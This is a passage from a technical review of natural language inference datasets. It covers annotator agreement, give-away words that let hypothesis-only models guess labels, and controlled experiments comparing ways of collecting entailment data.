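JOCI comes last, which fits the argument. But SNLI and MultiNLI, which share a protocol, are eight points apart, a wider gap than the one between MultiNLI and JOCI. With about 100 pairs per dataset, these differences could also be chance. The recast data have an advantage because two labels are easier to match than three. PASCAL may have shown the least variation because its organisers had removed disputed pairs before publication.

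The source text seems to matter even when the protocol stays the same. In ChaosNLI, the same kind of workers followed the same instructions to label pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, and the original label of each pair had won three votes out of five. Choi found that label entropy was about a quarter of a bit higher for MultiNLI than for SNLI, after controlling for sentence length and grammatical complexity. This difference was about eight times as large as the one associated with words like "not" and "most".

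Longer passages may increase disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people two related words, then the same words in a pair of sentences, and then the sentences with a full paragraph as the premise. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue from reading more could explain some of this rise. But evidence for separate clusters of opinion was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words, and tired readers answering at random would not produce clusters.

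Agreement also varies between texts in judged datasets. Shaik and colleagues used the same judging protocol for three scientific fields and got a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 for psychology, 0.70 for engineering and 0.65 for public health. They attribute the differences to the complexity of the texts, but they hired different annotators for each field, so the differences could come from the annotators instead.

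*IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021), which presents an Indonesian dataset, gives a better idea of how much the annotators matter. Twenty-seven computer science students and five of the researchers wrote hypotheses to fit given labels, and others then checked them. In the first round, two checkers both agreed with the writer on 74.3% of the students' pairs and 80.0% of the researchers'. Agreement was higher on the researchers' pairs even though their premises were longer, averaging 31 words compared with about 20. But the researchers had also been asked to cover a range of linguistic phenomena, so the two groups weren't doing quite the same task. Expert involvement doesn't always raise agreement, as Parrish and colleagues found when linguists pushed crowd workers towards harder examples.

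Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence that instructions themselves matter. For *OCNLI*, a Chinese dataset, they tried four versions of the writing task, taking premises from the same pool of texts and writers from the same group of 145 language students. Four other people then labelled a sample of each version.

| Writing task | Pairs checked | All five labels agree |
|---|---|---|
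| One hypothesis per label | 1,919 | 62.1% |
| Three hypotheses per label | 1,994 | 63.5% |
| Three, with a bonus for variety and for avoiding negation | 3,000 | 57.2% |
| Three, with a limit on negation in contradictions | 3,000 | 57.6% |

Asking for more hypotheses made no clear difference. Discouraging easy ones lowered unanimity by about five or six points, which is more than chance would explain in samples of this size. This fits the idea that elicited pairs are easy to agree on partly because writers choose easy cases.

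However, all four of Hu and colleagues' tasks involved writing, so they show that the protocol can affect disagreement but not how writing compares with judging. In comparisons that include both written and judged datasets, the source texts also differ. To separate the effect of the protocol from that of the source text, people need to write hypotheses for some premises and judge ready-made ones for others from the same source, as they did in one experiment discussed below.

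## Can the label be guessed without the premise?

Annotators can agree on every label in a dataset and still miss clues that reveal the labels, because they read one pair at a time. A model trained on half a million pairs can find patterns that no single pair shows. To look for such clues, researchers remove the premises and train a model on only the hypotheses and labels. If this hypothesis-only model beats the majority baseline on new pairs, the hypotheses must contain information about their labels.

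### Balanced overall, lopsided word by word

Each of SNLI's labels covers about a third of the pairs, but the balance need not hold among the pairs that contain a particular word. For a word *w* and a label *l*, Poliak and colleagues calculated

*p*(*l*|*w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

which is the number of times the word occurs in hypotheses with that label, divided by all its occurrences. For a word that has nothing to do with the labels, this should be about a third for each label. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times in the SNLI hypotheses they counted, and its *p*(*l*|*w*) for contradiction was 0.88. About 95 of the 108 uses were therefore in contradictions, when a base rate of one third would give 36.

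A skew like this barely shows in the label proportions of the whole dataset. Suppose 108 hypotheses in a set of 10,000 contain "sleeping", and exactly a third of the set are contradictions. Of the other 9,892 hypotheses, 32.7% are still contradictions. Other words are skewed towards other labels, which offsets the difference. For example, 93% of the 44 uses of "tall" were in neutral hypotheses, and 90% of the 20 uses of "instrument" were in entailments.

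Rare words can look like clues by accident. Poliak and colleagues listed only words with at least five uses, but if the three labels are equally likely, a word with five uses has a 1 in 81 chance of having them all under one label. A large vocabulary contains many such words. "Opposing", with all five of its uses in entailments, may be one of them. Chance can't explain "Nobody", which occurred 52 times and always in a contradiction. The figure for "sleeping" also holds up in a larger sample. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* found 1,747 uses in part of SNLI's training set, 84% of them in contradictions.

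Even a strong clue adds little by itself. In the set of 10,000, a program that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping" gets about 59 more pairs right than one that guesses at random, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. A high score without the premise therefore requires many clues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* trained a simple word-counting classifier on SNLI's hypotheses, and it was right 64% of the time. With only the ten most informative words, it narrowly beat the majority baseline.

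### The habits behind the words

Three groups of researchers reported in 2018 that a program could guess many of SNLI's labels without the premises. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier whose input is single words and pairs of neighbouring words, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with a baseline of 34.3% from always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% for the genres that appear in the training set and 52.3% for the others, with baselines of about 35%.

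They traced the clues to shortcuts that crowd workers took. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis says there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one says she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction says she is not taking money for them. Each follows a common habit:

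- For entailments, workers made the premise vaguer. "Dog" became "animal", "guitar" became "instrument", and an exact number became "some" or "at least".
- For neutral hypotheses, they added something the premise didn't mention, such as a reason, a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad".
- For contradictions, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or described an incompatible scene. Cats are common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

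Poliak and colleagues explain "sleeping" in the same way. Photo captions mostly describe people doing things, and saying that a person is sleeping contradicts almost any activity. Workers had no incentive to think of a subtler contradiction.

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. In SNLI's sample sentences, the entailment example replaced dogs in a field with "animals outdoors", and the neutral example added a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that these examples primed the workers, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving other workers a different example.

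A hypothesis's length is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers evidently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

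To see how much the clues helped models that could read the premise, Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair "easy" if their hypothesis-only model got it right and "hard" if it did not. The best of the three models they tested, all from 2016 to 2018, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, found a similar gap and also tested two neural networks built to read both sentences, replacing every word of the premises with a symbol for an unknown word. The networks still scored 54.1% and 48.6%, well above the 34.3% baseline.

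Deleting the easy pairs would not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a clue to those labels instead. The easy pairs are also correct examples of things a model has to learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

### Ten datasets without their premises

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on all ten datasets in their comparison. They used a version of InferSent, a neural network from 2017, that read only the hypothesis. The table lists the datasets from largest to smallest. The last column shows how much of the majority baseline's error the model removed, or

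(*a* − *m*) / (1 − *m*),

where *a* is the model's accuracy and *m* is the majority baseline.

| Dataset | Protocol | Pairs | Labels | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 3 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 53% |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | 425,000 | 3 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 31% |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 2 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 61% |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 2 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 9% |
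| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 3 | 57.3% | 62.6% | 13% |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 2 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 16% |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 3 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0% |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 3 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 2 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0% |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

The MultiNLI figures are for development pairs in the genres used for training, because the test labels were not public. On the four smallest datasets, the model gave every pair the majority label. On SPR, it beat 80.6%, the best published result for a model that read both sentences.

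### Bad grammar and general knowledge

Few frequent words in FN+ are strongly associated with one label, so the clues to its labels must come from somewhere else. Grammar was one possible clue, since poor paraphrases had left many not-entailed hypotheses ungrammatical. To check this, Poliak and colleagues read 200 hypotheses, 50 from each combination of true label and guessed label.

| True label | Model's guess | Grammatical |
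|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Entailed | 88% |
| Entailed | Not-entailed | 68% |
| Not-entailed | Entailed | 38% |
| Not-entailed | Not-entailed | 20% |

The model answered "entailed" more often for grammatical sentences, whatever the true label. The samples are small, but the gap is about 20 points for both labels, which suggests that the model was using grammar or something closely related. However, the clue was not very strong. On the development set, the model answered "not-entailed" for 76% of the not-entailed pairs but also for 56% of the entailed ones.

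SPR's hypotheses follow fixed templates, so workers' writing habits don't affect them. Without the premise, the model could still correctly accept that experts were sentient and reject that a campaign was, because experts in general are sentient and campaigns are not. It failed when the hypothesis referred to "Some" or "Each side", which don't reveal what kind of thing is meant.

The templates themselves are also informative, since some properties are nearly always present or absent. On the development set, choosing the more common label for each of the 16 properties would give 74.9%, so about ten of the model's 21 points above the majority baseline could come from recognising the template. The other 11 must come from what fills it. The improvement was largest for properties that depend on what kind of thing the participant is:

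| Property | Always the more common label | Hypothesis-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Was aware of being involved | 59.9% | 88.7% |
| Was used in carrying out the event | 52.7% | 77.3% |
| Was sentient | 76.3% | 94.4% |
| Changed possession | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Was stationary during the event | 96.3% | 96.4% |

It may not be a fault that a label can be guessed without the premise. A program can make the guess using a true fact, such as that experts are sentient, or using only a habit of SNLI's workers, such as mentioning cats when writing contradictions. Poliak and colleagues accept this difference but argue that interesting inferences should depend on both sentences. They cite a 2005 definition by Glickman and colleagues, under which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. Under that definition, no ordinary news story entails that Paris is the capital of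 France, because the reader already knew it.

They don't explain the gains on JOCI and SciTail. General knowledge may help with JOCI too, because some of its machine-written hypotheses, such as "The flooring is a horizontal surface", are likely to be true regardless of the premise.

### Named entities and other recast data

The named-entity part of the Diverse NLI Collection is a more extreme case. Poliak and colleagues trained InferSent separately on each part of the collection, with and without the premises, and it labeled the statements about named entities almost as accurately without premises.

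| Source annotations | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 50.0% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| VerbCorner | 50.0% | 76.8% | 88.6% |
| Event factuality | 50.0% | 69.1% | 83.1% |
| MegaVeridicality | 66.7% | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| Relations | 59.5% | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Puns | 50.0% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Sentiment | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| VerbNet | 53.7% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

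A name like "Hong Kong" gives the answer without any sentence around it. Reading the premise added only one point.

For other parts, the scores show how an unbalanced source survives a balanced template. In MegaVeridicality, exactly one of the three possible answers is entailed by each premise. Let *a* be the share of premises for which the most common of the three answers is correct. If *a* is more than half, a program that always accepts that answer and rejects the other two will be right in

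(1 + 2*a*) / 3

of all cases. The observed 77.8% corresponds to an *a* of about two thirds. So the model could have reached its score just by learning that one of the three answers is correct for two thirds of the premises.

The labels in the pun data may also be guessable without the premise. If about 60% of the source sentences are puns, always accepting "heard a pun" and rejecting "did not hear a pun" scores about 60%. InferSent got the same score with the premises as without them, which suggests that it learned only this rule. But the premises did contain the answer. After first training on the whole collection, InferSent reached 93.2% with both sentences, while the hypothesis-only version stayed at 60.0%.

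### Is the protocol the cause?

Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by construction method (elicitation, judging or recasting) across their ten datasets. The two elicited datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, have large gains, and crowd workers' habits explain where the give-away words come from. But the size of the gain differs greatly between the two, although they share a protocol. SPR and the named-entity data are also highly guessable, and both are recast.

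Across the ten datasets, size is a better predictor of a gain than protocol is. The model gained nothing on the four datasets with 10,000 pairs or fewer but did gain on all six larger ones. The same pattern holds in the Diverse NLI Collection, where the two parts without a gain, sentiment and VerbNet, are the only ones in the table with fewer than 10,000 pairs. A small dataset may contain as many clues as a large one but too few examples for a model to learn them.

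A hypothesis-only model can miss clues in a small dataset because it has too little data to learn from. When Poliak and colleagues trained the model on the whole collection first and then on VerbNet, its VerbNet score rose from 46.0% to 68.9%, about 15 points above the majority baseline. The same training did not help with sentiment, so a small dataset can also lack clues that this model can find.

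DPR probably contains clues to the label too. A person could often label a hypothesis like "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" without seeing the premise, because "People raise dogs because people are obedient" makes no sense. The model's 50% score therefore reflects what a small network could learn from so few pairs. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) warns similarly about hypothesis-only scores from its own small training sets.

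Tsuchiya compared SNLI with SICK, two datasets that describe everyday scenes, draw on photo captions and have similar vocabularies. Given only the hypotheses, his classifier scored 63.3% on SNLI but 56.7% on SICK, the same as always guessing SICK's most common label. He suggests that the difference may arise because people wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while rules produced SICK's. But the amount of training data could also explain it, since he had 549,367 training pairs for SNLI and only 4,500 for SICK.

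Skewed labels make clues harder to detect as well. Tsuchiya's classifier multiplies the overall share of each label by the probability of the hypothesis's words under that label, and chooses the label with the highest product. It therefore abandons the majority label *m* for another label *l* only if

*P*(words|*l*) / *P*(words|*m*) > *P*(*m*) / *P*(*l*).

SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so even a slight clue towards one label changes the best guess. In SICK's training set, neutral pairs are about twice as common as entailment pairs and nearly four times as common as contradiction pairs, so a clue must be stronger to change the guess from "neutral". A clue of the same strength could raise the score on SNLI and leave it unchanged on SICK. The hypothesis-only classifier answered "neutral" for 4,919 of SICK's 4,927 test pairs.

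Scores are also hard to compare between two-label and three-label datasets. Tsuchiya published the full counts of his classifier's guesses on SNLI, so one can merge neutral and contradiction into not-entailed and rescore the same guesses.

| SNLI scored with | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only | Gain | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 34.3% | 63.3% | 29.0 points | 44% |
| Two labels | 65.7% | 75.1% | 9.4 points | 27% |

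Merging the labels cuts the gain by two thirds, even though the hypotheses and guesses stay the same. A classifier trained on two labels might do slightly better, but the comparison still shows how much of SNLI's apparent lead comes from having three balanced labels. SPR is worse than SNLI when measured by the error removed, although the relative increases Poliak and colleagues reported, 101% for SNLI and 32% for SPR, make SNLI look three times as bad.

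Even within one dataset, a hypothesis-only model's gain over the majority baseline depends on that baseline. The model scored 66.6% on both the development and test sets of SciTail. This was 16 points above the baseline on the development set but less than seven points above it on the test set, because the two sets have different label proportions.

Word statistics allow a fairer comparison because they don't require a model to learn anything. MPE's hypotheses also began as captions that people wrote for photographs, but nobody wrote them to fit a label, and its common words are only slightly associated with particular labels. The most frequent word on its list for contradiction is "sitting", with a *p*(*l*|*w*) of 0.51 in 88 uses, while "sleeping" in SNLI has 0.88 in a similar number of uses. This supports the view that writing to a label creates give-away words, although MPE's captions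 were also simplified, which may have removed some. The protocol therefore seems to influence what kind of clue appears, but the ten scores aren't enough to tell how much of the difference in accuracy it causes.

### Why a failed test doesn't prove a dataset clean

A hypothesis-only model can find only clues visible in the hypothesis. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, planted clues in SNLI to show how much such a model can miss. In one version, they copied each hypothesis three times, once with each label, and replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different labels and can't do better than chance, while a model that sees both parts can read the answer in the premise.

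A premise-only model would catch that trick, so they also hid the label in a combination of two code words, one added to the premise and one to the hypothesis:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

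Each code word occurs once with each label, so if the combinations are equally common, its *p*(*l*|*w*) is one third for each of the three labels. Knowing only one of the sentences doesn't help predict the label, but knowing both is always enough to determine it.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a real clue of this sort in SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. It now correctly labelled 15% of the pairs that had been "hard". For the hypothesis that a young boy is crying, the extra word "camera" changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction, apparently because children in SNLI usually smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact, since no person would accept "camera" as a contradiction of crying. The model's answer could also count as a weak guess about the scene, but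 not as the inference that the dataset was meant to test.

Two of the datasets on which the hypothesis-only model failed have simple clues that a model can use only if it sees both sentences. In ADD-1, the inserted adjective alone is a strong clue, but a program has to compare the two sentences to see which adjective is new. In SICK, negative words appear in most contradictions, but they also appear in pairs that combine two different captions, and most of those pairs are probably neutral. A negative word is therefore a much better clue when the rest of the hypothesis matches the premise.

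*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports another clue of this kind. The hypothesis tends to use more common words than the premise in entailed pairs, and rarer words in other pairs. In data from the RTE challenges, the hypotheses have an average frequency score of 62 in entailed pairs and 60 in the rest, while the premises score 61 and 73, so a hypothesis-only model would miss most of the pattern. In MultiNLI, the premises score 69 in both groups, while the hypotheses score 73 and 66, so the clue is visible without the premise.

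Dataset makers still treat a low hypothesis-only score as evidence that a dataset is free of artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models with 27 billion parameters got F1 scores between 21% and 29% from the hypotheses alone. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts because these scores are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. But F1 can fall below 33.3% even when accuracy doesn't. On a balanced three-label dataset, a program that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 33.3% and an average F1 of only 16.7%. Scores in the twenties may just mean that the models gave one label more often than the others when they had no premise. And if nobody trained the models on the dataset's hypotheses, they couldn't have learned which patterns in them predict the label.

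### Why a successful test doesn't prove that models cheat

A model that could ignore the premise may use it anyway. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with the 2019 language model RoBERTa, which scored 70% on SNLI without the premises and 91% with them. The researchers picked 300 test pairs that a simpler model could label from surface clues, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, they changed a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field to one about a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which changed the label of "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from contradiction to entailment.

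A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer and been wrong nearly every time. RoBERTa gave the new label for about 73% of the rewritten pairs, while a model based on words and short phrases did so for only 16%. Among the pairs that had become entailments, RoBERTa was right for 90% of those that had been contradictions but only 42% of those that had been neutral. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and found that models trained on both parts of the input may still rely on one, depending on the task and the data.

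### What newer models find in the same hypotheses

The clues are in the datasets, so newer models can still use them. Since 2018, scores without the premise have hardly changed on SNLI but have risen on MultiNLI.

| Year | Source | Hypothesis-only model | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| 2018 | Poliak and colleagues | InferSent | 69.0% | 55.5% |
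| 2019 | Nie and colleagues | RoBERTa | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| 2025 | *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* | BERT | 72% | – |
| 2025 | *Entailed Between the Lines* | T5-XXL | 70.9% | 64.2% |

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the two datasets together, and *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) used T5-XXL, a much larger model than the rest. SNLI's scores have levelled off at around 71%, which may be close to the highest score possible from its hypotheses alone. MultiNLI's clues seem to be subtler, so only stronger models detect them. Poliak and colleagues suggested in 2018 that MultiNLI's range of genres might make it less biased than SNLI, whose labels were then 13 or 14 points easier to guess. By 2025 the gap was about seven points, so roughly half of MultiNLI's apparent advantage came from the weakness of the earlier models.

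Smaller models guess fewer labels correctly from the hypothesis alone. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) got 61.6% on SNLI with the small version of ELECTRA using only the hypotheses, and 89.4% using the premises as well. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) gives two different hypothesis-only scores for the same small model, 57.7% and 45.8%, so that result is hard to use.

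Román Jaimes also counted pairs of neighbouring words in the whole training set. "Nobody is" occurred 1,784 times, essentially always in a contradiction, and "at home" occurred 1,848 times, 93% of them in contradictions. He then had a language model rewrite premises so that the same hypothesis got a different label, which split the word pairs he targeted evenly between two labels. After further training on these examples, the small ELECTRA model labelled both the original and the rewritten example correctly in 81.0% of cases, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell by only one point.

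SNLI's hard pairs remain harder for newer systems, but clues in the hypothesis may not be the only reason. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) had an image generator draw each premise and GPT-4o judge the hypotheses against the picture. This system did considerably worse on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, as did a version of RoBERTa trained for entailment. Ignatev and colleagues think both may rely on clues. But they hadn't trained GPT-4o on SNLI's labels, so it had less opportunity to learn that "sleeping" signals a contradiction. The hard pairs may also be harder to judge or have more doubtful labels. If so, the gap between easy and hard pairs overstates how much a model depends on clues.

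## What changes when only the protocol changes?

Existing elicited and judged datasets differ in their texts, workers and sizes as well as their protocols. A few experiments have kept most of these things the same and changed only the task. Two from 2020 compare different tasks for human workers, and one from 2025 gives the crowd workers' instructions to language models.

### Writing and judging for the same money

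In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020), Vania, Chen and Bowman assumed that labelling a pair takes less time than writing a sentence. The same money should therefore pay for more judged pairs than written ones, which could make up for some loss of quality. They spent $1,791 on each dataset of news sentences and $1,445 on each dataset of Wikipedia sentences, aiming to pay workers $15 an hour. A written hypothesis cost 30 or 40 cents and a label cost 15 or 17.5 cents, so the same budget paid for about 3,000 written pairs or more than 6,000 judged ones.

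The writing task copied MultiNLI's, in which workers write one hypothesis for each label. In the first judging task, workers labelled pairs of similar sentences that a program had found. The program took a random sentence, fetched the 1,000 most similar ones from a very large collection, and ranked them by features such as how many words, subjects and names they shared with the original sentence. For news, it also checked whether both sentences were from the same month.

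The researchers worried that this would produce too few entailments, so they tuned the pairing towards balance. In each of 100 trials, a model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI predicted labels for the selected pairs. An optimiser then adjusted the weights of the features and the number of pairs kept, to make

*D* = Σ ⅓ log(⅓ / *qₗ*)

as small as possible, where *qₗ* is the share of pairs that the model gave label *l*. *D* is 0 when each label has exactly a third, and grows as the shares move apart.

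The second judging task used WikiMatrix, a collection of Wikipedia sentences matched with similar sentences in other languages. The researchers took English sentences with a match in German, French, Indonesian, Japanese or Czech, and machine-translated the match into English. Some matches are true translations and others only share a topic, so the pairs range from paraphrases to unrelated sentences. They did not tune this set, because the same model already predicted nearly equal shares of each label.

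The table gives the label proportions of the training sets. The last two columns come from test sets of 250 pairs each, where every pair had five labels.

| Protocol and source | Training pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Individual label matches gold | No gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 2,734 | 33.5% | 33.2% | 33.4% | 78.7% | 13.1% |
| Written, Wikipedia | 2,740 | 33.3% | 33.0% | 33.7% | 76.4% | 10.0% |
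| Similar sentences, news | 6,627 | 21.8% | 39.2% | 39.1% | 72.9% | 15.8% |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | 6,174 | 23.5% | 36.1% | 40.4% | 74.1% | 11.9% |
| Translated, Wikipedia | 6,189 | 34.7% | 34.0% | 31.4% | 72.8% | 14.6% |

When people wrote the sentences, each label made up a third of the data because the protocol set a quota. When a program paired similar sentences instead, people labeled well under a third of the pairs as entailment, even though the selection had been tuned to balance the labels. The tuning could only balance a model's predictions, and people may have labeled fewer pairs as entailment than the model did. Models trained on such data tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, and the program had chosen these pairs partly for their shared words.

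Contradictions make up about 40% of the similar pairs, compared with 14.5% of SICK. The judges' assumptions about whether two sentences refer to the same thing probably explain part of this difference. One judge labelled "Its flowers are pale yellow to white and spherical" as contradicting a sentence about flowers that are funnel-shaped and pink to white. The two contradict each other only if they describe the same plant, and nothing in the text shows that they do. Another judge made the opposite choice, labelling as neutral a translated pair in which Marcus Claudius abducts "her" on the way to school in one sentence and "him" in the other.

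### Agreement, with the source and the workers held constant

Annotators agreed more on the written pairs, which fits the idea that writers choose clear cases. For news, individual labels matched the gold label 5.8 percentage points more often for written pairs than for pairs of similar sentences. For Wikipedia, written pairs were 2.3 points higher than pairs of similar sentences and 3.6 points higher than translated pairs. With only 250 pairs per set, the Wikipedia differences could be chance.

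The change of workers seems to have mattered more than the change of protocol. In MultiNLI, individual labels match the gold label 88.7% of the time, ten points more than in the new written news data, although the task was the same. Vania and colleagues think this is probably because they recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, while MultiNLI used Hybrid. The source texts also differed, but agreement was well below MultiNLI's in both new sets of written pairs.

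### The clue moves from the words to the overlap

The researchers also trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. The labels in these small test sets are unevenly distributed, so the table compares each score with the share of the most common label.

| Training and test data | Largest class in the test set | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 38.1% | 47.8% | +9.7 |
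| Written, Wikipedia | 35.5% | 32.1% | −3.4 |
| Similar sentences, news | 44.3% | 38.8% | −5.5 |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | 45.0% | 44.6% | −0.4 |
| Translated, Wikipedia | 40.5% | 32.4% | −8.1 |

The 44.6% for the similar Wikipedia sentences is well above a third, but a program that always answered "contradiction" would have scored slightly higher.

The written Wikipedia data look clean in this table because the model trained on them did not learn the clues to the labels that they contain. It scored 33.2%, 32.1%, 44.3%, 45.0% and 29.3% on the five new test sets, which are exactly the shares of contradictions in those sets, so it had evidently learned to answer "contradiction" every time. A model trained on a similar number of MultiNLI hypotheses scored 50.4% on the same written Wikipedia pairs, 15 points above the largest class.

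The MultiNLI model also scored eight points higher than always guessing the largest class on the written news, but it scored lower than that baseline on all three judged test sets. The habits of MultiNLI's writers therefore helped predict what other writers did three years later, but not how people labelled ready-made pairs. This result is better evidence about the protocol than the scores of models trained on each dataset, because those scores depend on how well each small training run went.

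The words that give away a label also differed between protocols. In both written datasets, "never" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction, as negation had been in SNLI and MultiNLI. In the dataset of similar Wikipedia sentences, the top three were "census", "population" and "2010". Wikipedia has thousands of near-identical sentences giving the 2010 population of different American towns, and a judge who assumes that two of them describe the same town will find that the numbers conflict. If that is the reason, these words reflect a topic on which the program found many conflicting sentences rather than a writer's habit.

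The judged pairs have a stronger clue that no hypothesis-only model can see. Vania and colleagues measured word overlap as

overlap = (different words found in both sentences) / (different words found in either sentence).

| Protocol and source | Overlap in entailments | In neutral pairs | In contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 23.5% | 18.1% | 18.4% |
| Written, Wikipedia | 31.2% | 22.7% | 23.4% |
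| Similar sentences, news | 46.6% | 23.0% | 21.8% |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | 52.7% | 29.7% | 31.7% |
| Translated, Wikipedia | 41.3% | 24.6% | 20.0% |

In the written news, word overlap with the premise is about five points higher for entailments than for other pairs. In the similar news sentences, it is about 24 points higher, so a program could do fairly well on them by answering "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A writer can deliberately express an entailment in new words, but a search program has to find one that already exists, and two independently written sentences rarely entail each other unless they are nearly the same. One published entailment consists of two versions of a report about the company that owned Burger King, which differ by only a few words.

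### Which pairs made better training data?

Vania and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and averaged its accuracy over nine test sets: the five new ones, MultiNLI and the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. For news, training on the written pairs gave an average of 56.6%, compared with 52.8% for the similar pairs, even though there were fewer than half as many written pairs. For Wikipedia, the written and similar pairs gave nearly the same average, 53.6% and 53.8%, while the translated pairs gave 48.7%. Adversarial NLI contributes little to the differences between these averages, because every model scored near chance on it.

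The researchers also tested transfer. They trained a model on one of the new datasets and then on a different language task, and compared its score on that task with the score of a model that had skipped the first step. They used two models and five tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

| First training set | BERT, average change | RoBERTa, average change |
|---|---|---|
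| Written, news | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Written, Wikipedia | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Similar sentences, news | +0.5 | −3.9 |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | +0.9 | −5.3 |
| Translated, Wikipedia | +0.6 | −3.7 |

The protocol made no visible difference with BERT, but the judged pairs lowered scores substantially with RoBERTa, the stronger model. The average loss for similar Wikipedia sentences was 5.3 points. More than half of that came from one task about ambiguous pronouns, where the score fell by 16.3 points. Without that task, the average loss was still 2.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the written Wikipedia pairs.

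So the case against judging is strong for the news sentences and for transfer with RoBERTa, and weak elsewhere. The experiment also compares the protocols at equal cost but not at equal label quality. Each judged training label came from a single worker, and nobody checked it. Collecting a second label for every pair would have used up judging's advantage in the number of pairs.

### Five ways to write a hypothesis

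Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, kept the writing and changed the task around it. A pool of 19 professional annotators produced 8,500 training examples under each of five protocols, all with premises from English Wikipedia:

- **Baseline:** the annotator reads a sentence and fills three empty boxes, as in MultiNLI.
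- **Paragraph:** the premise is a whole paragraph, which should allow more complex inferences.
- **Edit the premise:** each box already contains a copy of the premise, and the annotator changes it to fit the label.
- **Edit another sentence:** each box contains a different sentence that resembles the premise.
- **Contrast:** the annotator sees the premise and a similar second sentence, and writes one statement that is true only of the first and one that is false only of the first.

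The contrast task has no neutral label because Bowman and colleagues could not find an intuitive way to ask for one and did not want to make a confusing task harder. A neutral version would presumably have needed a statement that the first sentence leaves open and the second settles, which is hard even to explain. The other four tasks keep the usual split of one third per label.

All four changes weakened the link between particular words and labels. In the baseline data, "never" appeared in 255 hypotheses, and 231 of them (91%) were contradictions. When the premises were paragraphs, 49 of 67 were (73%). When annotators wrote hypotheses by editing the premise, no negation word was among the top four clues, and the strongest clue was "years", with 135 of its 239 uses (56%) in neutral pairs. Annotators who start from an existing sentence can make it false by changing a name or a date, so they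 have less need for "never".

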